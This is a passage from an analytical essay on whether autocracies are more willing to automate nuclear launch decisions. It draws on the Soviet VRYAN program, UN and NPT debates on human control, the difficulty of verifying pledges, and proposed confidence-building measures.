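At best, outsiders can observe only the last column. The insecure government builds the system because it has more to gain, which is the reason Horowitz and colleagues gave in 2019. Johnson's claim adds something to theirs only if autocracies are also more ignorant of the risks, or more indifferent to them, than other states.

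The reason a government discounts the risks also determines what might change its mind. Evidence that the system is unreliable could persuade the unaware government, but not the indifferent one, which already knows this, or the insecure one, which would need to feel safer.

### How closed regimes might misjudge

Intelligence services may tell an autocrat what he expects to hear. Drawing on Keren Yarhi-Milo's book *Knowing the Adversary*, Johnson suggests that slanted assessments could make such a leader overconfident about handling foreign threats. But he also expects autocrats who fear for their regimes to assume the worst about an enemy. Overconfidence makes a dead hand seem less necessary, whereas fear makes it seem more so. In either case, the ruler may misjudge the machine's reliability, because he depends on subordinates for that information too.

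Subordinates who fear punishment may also hide technical faults. Soviet engineers learned from tests in 1983 that inserting the control rods in some reactors could briefly increase their power, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know this when their reactor exploded in 1986. Democracies have similar failures. Earlier that year, American managers had overruled engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather. A public inquiry exposed that mistake within months, while Soviet officials at first mainly blamed Chernobyl's operators. But every country keeps its nuclear command secret, so democracies lose much of the benefit of public scrutiny where it would matter most.

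Official dogma might make it hard to admit that a prized weapon has flaws, depending on what the dogma is. Mao taught that people, not weapons, decide wars, and a party that insists on commanding the army has an ideological reason to keep machines from commanding it. But Johnson thinks the Chinese military's faith in scientific planning could encourage automation bias.

Autocrats also don't answer to voters, which is one reason Johnson expects democracies to be more hesitant about nuclear AI. But voters can restrain a government only if they know what it is doing, and Eisenhower kept his pre-delegation secret. Allies and launch procedures may be better safeguards, because allied officials and military lawyers can sometimes see plans that are hidden from voters.

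### VRYAN and the war scare

The best historical example of a closed regime misleading itself with a computer is VRYAN (from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack"). Johnson describes it as a Soviet program meant to warn leaders of a pre-emptive American strike. Its data were often biased, and he argues that this created a feedback loop, increasing the Kremlin's fear that the United States was seeking first-strike superiority.

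A 1990 review of the 1983 war scare by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advised the White House, describes how the program worked. The government declassified the review in 2015. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had built a model with about 40,000 weighted military, economic and political factors. The model fixed American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it. Its designers thought a Soviet score of 60 would be safe enough, but by 1984 the score had fallen to about 45.

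Even with perfect data, this score could not have shown that an attack was coming, because it measured relative strength and not whether the United States intended to attack. The score would have alarmed a Soviet leader who believed that the United States would strike once it was strong enough, but the model was built on that assumption and provided no evidence for it.

KGB officers abroad were also looking for signs of war preparations, such as lights burning late in government offices. Oleg Gordievsky, an officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They sent alarming reports anyway because Moscow had asked for them, and Moscow took the reports as a reason to ask for more.

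A calculation with invented numbers shows how misleading such reports can be. Suppose an analyst in Moscow thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the United States is preparing to attack. Honest KGB stations would report warning signs 80% of the time before an attack and 20% of the time when none is coming. If six stations independently report signs, the chance rises to about 80%. But suppose officers afraid of a reprimand report signs 99% of the time before an attack and 95% of the time when none is coming. The same six reports then raise the chance only to about 0.13%. An analyst who did not know about the pressure on the officers would still estimate about 80%, as would a computer program that treated their reports as honest.

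The American board thought Soviet leaders' fear might have been genuine and that the United States might inadvertently have put relations on a hair trigger. It criticised American intelligence estimates from 1984 for dismissing the fear too confidently, so analysts in a democracy had also misled their leaders. Some historians, including Simon Miles, doubt that Soviet leaders came as close to panic as the board suggested.

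VRYAN supports the idea that leaders of closed regimes can be unaware of the flaws in their own systems. But it led Soviet leaders to overestimate the danger of an American attack, which is different from discounting the risk of accidents. It also did not control any weapons. Fear of an attack might make a government want a dead hand more, but most of the evidence suggests that the Soviet leadership rejected a fully automatic one during the same period.

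### Caution in autocracies and risk in democracies

That decision is the best evidence against the idea that autocracies are indifferent to the risks of automation. The recorded reasons for it were the risk of accidental war and the fear of being unable to stop a launch. The officials who rejected the system served a secretive one-party state that feared a first strike, but they still kept officers in the bunker because of these dangers.

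As far as the record shows, their reasons were practical, and nobody objected that a machine should not decide to kill millions of people. The Soviet case therefore fits Johnson's narrower claim about ethical risks, although the lack of recorded moral objections is weak evidence that nobody had them. The case also does not show that autocracies care less about ethics than democracies, because American planners at the time were also preparing to kill enormous numbers of civilians.

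A ruler who guards his own power may also have selfish reasons to avoid dangerous automation, even if he does not care about the people it would kill. Johnson himself reports that nuclear-armed states generally agree machines should not make decisions directly affecting nuclear command, partly because nobody can fully explain or predict what machine-learning systems will do.

Horowitz suggests that armed forces may be more cautious than governments. He can imagine officers resisting unproven AI while political leaders, who expect wars to be fought at machine speed, press them to adopt it. If so, an autocracy that promotes officers for loyalty may have fewer who dare to object than a democracy, where officers can speak more freely but must still carry out lawful orders.

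Democracies have accepted serious nuclear risks when they thought the alternative was worse. In the 1960s the United States kept bombers armed with hydrogen bombs in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all. Its leaders knew that these bombers could crash, but for years they considered this less dangerous than leaving them on the ground. One crashed in Spain in 1966 and another in Greenland in 1968, and both scattered radioactive material. The government ended the routine flights only after the second crash. If an autocracy accepted a similar risk from a dead hand, that would not show that it cared less about accidents.

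### Promises to keep humans in control

Public pledges are another test of the hypothesis, since a government that cared about the risks might be expected to promise to limit them. In July 2022 France, Britain and the United States submitted a joint paper to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have given up nuclear weapons and five nuclear powers have promised to pursue disarmament. They said they would keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions about using nuclear weapons.

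In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz takes their statement as a sign that even the United States and China share an interest in avoiding inadvertent war. The 2022 pledge is broader because it also covers actions critical to informing that decision, which should include judging whether an attack is under way. A government could keep to the 2024 statement while leaving that judgement to software alone.

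Mexico then proposed a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command. The General Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. According to UN records, it demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems until states have eliminated the weapons. The resolution thus covers whole command systems, including communications, as well as the decision to use nuclear weapons.

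No nuclear-armed state supported it, according to Mennesson and Harjani's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026). At the earlier committee stage, the opponents were Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States, according to *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

| State | Position on human control | Resolution 80/23 |
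|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Joint pledge in 2022 | Opposed |
| China | Joint statement with the United States in 2024 | Did not support |
| Russia | Has said in some form that humans will keep control | Opposed |
| India, Pakistan | Have said in some form that humans will keep control | Did not support |
| North Korea | No known pledge; a 2022 law promises an "automatic" strike | Opposed |
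| Israel | No known pledge | Opposed |

Voting against the resolution probably didn't show indifference to the risks. If it did, Britain and France would be more indifferent than Pakistan, which is hard to believe because they had already made a similar promise of their own. They may have objected to the resolution's wording or to its link with disarmament. In its preamble, the resolution (UN General Assembly, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025) describes the total elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use. A government that intends to keep its weapons might vote against such a text whatever it thinks about AI.

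The Assembly also adopted a broader resolution on military AI that day, by 167 votes to 5, which arranged informal talks in Geneva on the technology's opportunities and challenges. The United States, Israel, Russia, North Korea and Burundi voted against it, while Britain and France did not. The votes therefore do not show that democracies are cautious and autocracies are careless.

### The treaty conferences of 2026

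The NPT's members met again in April and May 2026. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) describes unusually broad early support for saying that humans must keep control of nuclear command, control and communications. Mexico, Indonesia, Switzerland, South Korea and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, all endorsed some version of this. Cambodia stressed that no state could delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system.

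Russia called the passage unnecessary, and the final draft left it out. Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to leave human responsibility for nuclear use unsettled so that they can bargain with it later. But they name only Russia as objecting, and the news site InDepthNews also reports that only Russia had opposed the passage in earlier drafts. The evidence is therefore stronger for Russia than for the other nuclear powers.

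Keeping the passage would not have produced an agreement anyway. The conference was the third in a row to end without a consensus document, according to the UN's *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, said that no single country had blocked consensus and that he had not put the draft to a decision because there was no consensus on it.

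Mexico continued its campaign in November 2026. *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (Luna, 2026) reports that its foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, said the country was promoting an initiative to keep AI from deciding on the use of weapons of mass destruction. Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat at the UN, gave some of the reasons at a forum later that month. He was concerned that fast AI could leave less time to calm a crisis and could bring bias and false information into military responses, according to *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026). He added that governments would have to track how complicated machines behave as well as interpret other countries' intentions, but accepted that AI might also help identify threats more accurately.

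On 4 December 2026, a conference of the parties to a different agreement, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. The treaty bans nuclear weapons and has 75 parties. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the conference, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). The declaration records what countries without nuclear weapons want, and it does not bind any country that could automate such weapons.

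### What Russia, North Korea and Pakistan have said

Russia's position is ambiguous. A government might call a promise unnecessary because it already keeps humans in control, or because it wants to avoid a commitment. General Karakayev's 2024 remark that replacing humans in the nuclear decision was "currently impractical" does not show which reason applies to Russia.

*Messages from Moscow*, an analysis of Russia's report to the 2026 NPT conference, shows that Russia also doubts whether more openness would reliably make nuclear war less likely. Russia adds in its report that an ill-considered policy could have the opposite effect. This position makes some sense for a state that fears a first strike, because knowing how its command system works could help an attacker to disable it.

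North Korea comes closest to Johnson's description. Its government opposed both UN resolutions, has made no known pledge of human control, and publicly threatens an automatic response. But it may make this threat because it understands how frightening automation sounds to its enemies. The threat works only if other governments take the danger seriously, so making it does not show that Kim Jong Un overlooks the danger. North Korea's constitution also provides for delegating nuclear decisions to a human organisation.

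Jensen and colleagues count Pakistan among the states that have said in some form that humans will keep control. Pakistan did not support resolution 80/23, but it did not oppose it in committee either. Of the three states, it has the least time to respond to an attack, so its public position gives little support to the idea that the most vulnerable states care least about the risks.

### Why pledges are hard to check

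Inspectors can count missiles and silos, but they cannot see from outside whether a person or a program makes the final decision. Even if a government let them watch an officer turn a key in a drill, the system could have another mode that needed no officer. Perimeter was normally off, so an inspector who visited on an ordinary day would have learned little about what it did in a crisis. A software update could also change the system after the inspectors left.

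A human in the loop may also have little choice. An officer might, for example, have 30 seconds to approve a strike recommended by software, no access to the sensor data, and orders to approve every recommendation. The government could still say that a human made the decision, and an inspector would find a person at the console. To judge whether the officer had control, the inspector would need to know the officer's orders, training and access to information, which are among the things a nuclear state is least likely to reveal.

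Governments can still learn something from defectors, intercepted messages and exercises. But Sethi and Samudra point out that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026. Any new arrangement for checking nuclear software would start without a working system for checking missile numbers, which is much easier.

Horowitz expects the states least secure in their second strikes to be the least willing to sign an agreement on human control. If they fear decapitation at machine speed, an automatic trigger may seem worth its risks. In the earlier table, the secure government loses nothing by promising not to build a dead hand, because it does not want one, while the insecure government gives up a system it values at twice the expected harm. An agreement might therefore attract mostly states that would have kept humans in control anyway.

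A government's decision to sign or refuse would not show whether it understood the risks and cared about them. Even a careful government would refuse if it were insecure, and one that planned to build a secret dead hand might sign to gain goodwill, knowing that nobody could check.

### What confidence-building measures could do

Horowitz proposes confidence-building measures because formal arms control is difficult. These are less formal steps to reduce the risk of a war neither side wants, and they include sharing information, allowing observers, agreeing on rules for military operations, and limiting readiness. The United States and the Soviet Union used such measures during the Cold War even though they remained enemies.

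His most relevant proposal is an agreement, or just shared practices, to keep a human in the loop for nuclear launch. States could still use AI to recognise patterns in early-warning data or to watch other countries' forces, which makes the proposal easier to accept than a ban on AI throughout nuclear command. The proposal would rule out a fully automatic dead hand, but an officer might still believe a machine's false alarm. An agreement that also required two independent kinds of sensor and let officers see the raw data would reduce that danger, but would be harder to negotiate and verify.

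Horowitz also suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules and notification procedures to prevent misunderstandings between American and Soviet ships. If a software fault sent an uncrewed aircraft towards another country's nuclear base, its owner could explain this through an agreed channel. The other side might not believe the explanation, since it is hard to prove that a software failure was an accident. Horowitz thinks such an agreement would work best in peacetime and says that the 1972 agreement only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. The new agreement would do nothing about a dead hand inside a country's own command system.

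Countries might also share technology or practices that make AI safer without making weapons more effective. Horowitz compares this with coded locks on warheads, but concedes that nobody yet knows how it would work technically. An early-warning program that raises fewer false alarms is safer, but it also makes its owner more confident about launching on warning. Even with coded locks, Pakistan hesitated to accept American components because it feared sabotage. Governments could more easily share general findings, such as how often operators follow wrong advice, because these reveal little about a particular system.

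Sixty countries have endorsed an American-led political declaration on responsible military use of AI, and an international commission has proposed legally binding limits on AI in nuclear command. Horowitz sees the declaration as the start of shared norms. A government indifferent to the risks might still hesitate to break such norms if it would lose allies or trade, but North Korea has accepted years of sanctions to keep its nuclear weapons.

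These measures would work best with a government that does not know the risks. Its engineers could learn from other countries' accidents, and foreign findings might give them a safer way to raise doubts at home. If a government accepts the risks because it fears a first strike, measures that reduce that fear would be the most useful. Its rivals could promise not to attack nuclear command systems, or keep the weapons best suited to decapitation farther away.

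Such restraint would have drawbacks for rivals, and the insecure state might not trust their promises. South Korea, for example, could ease Kim's fear of decapitation by dropping its plans to strike the North's leadership. But it adopted those plans to deter him from using nuclear weapons, and if it dropped them, it could not check whether he had given up automatic retaliation in return.
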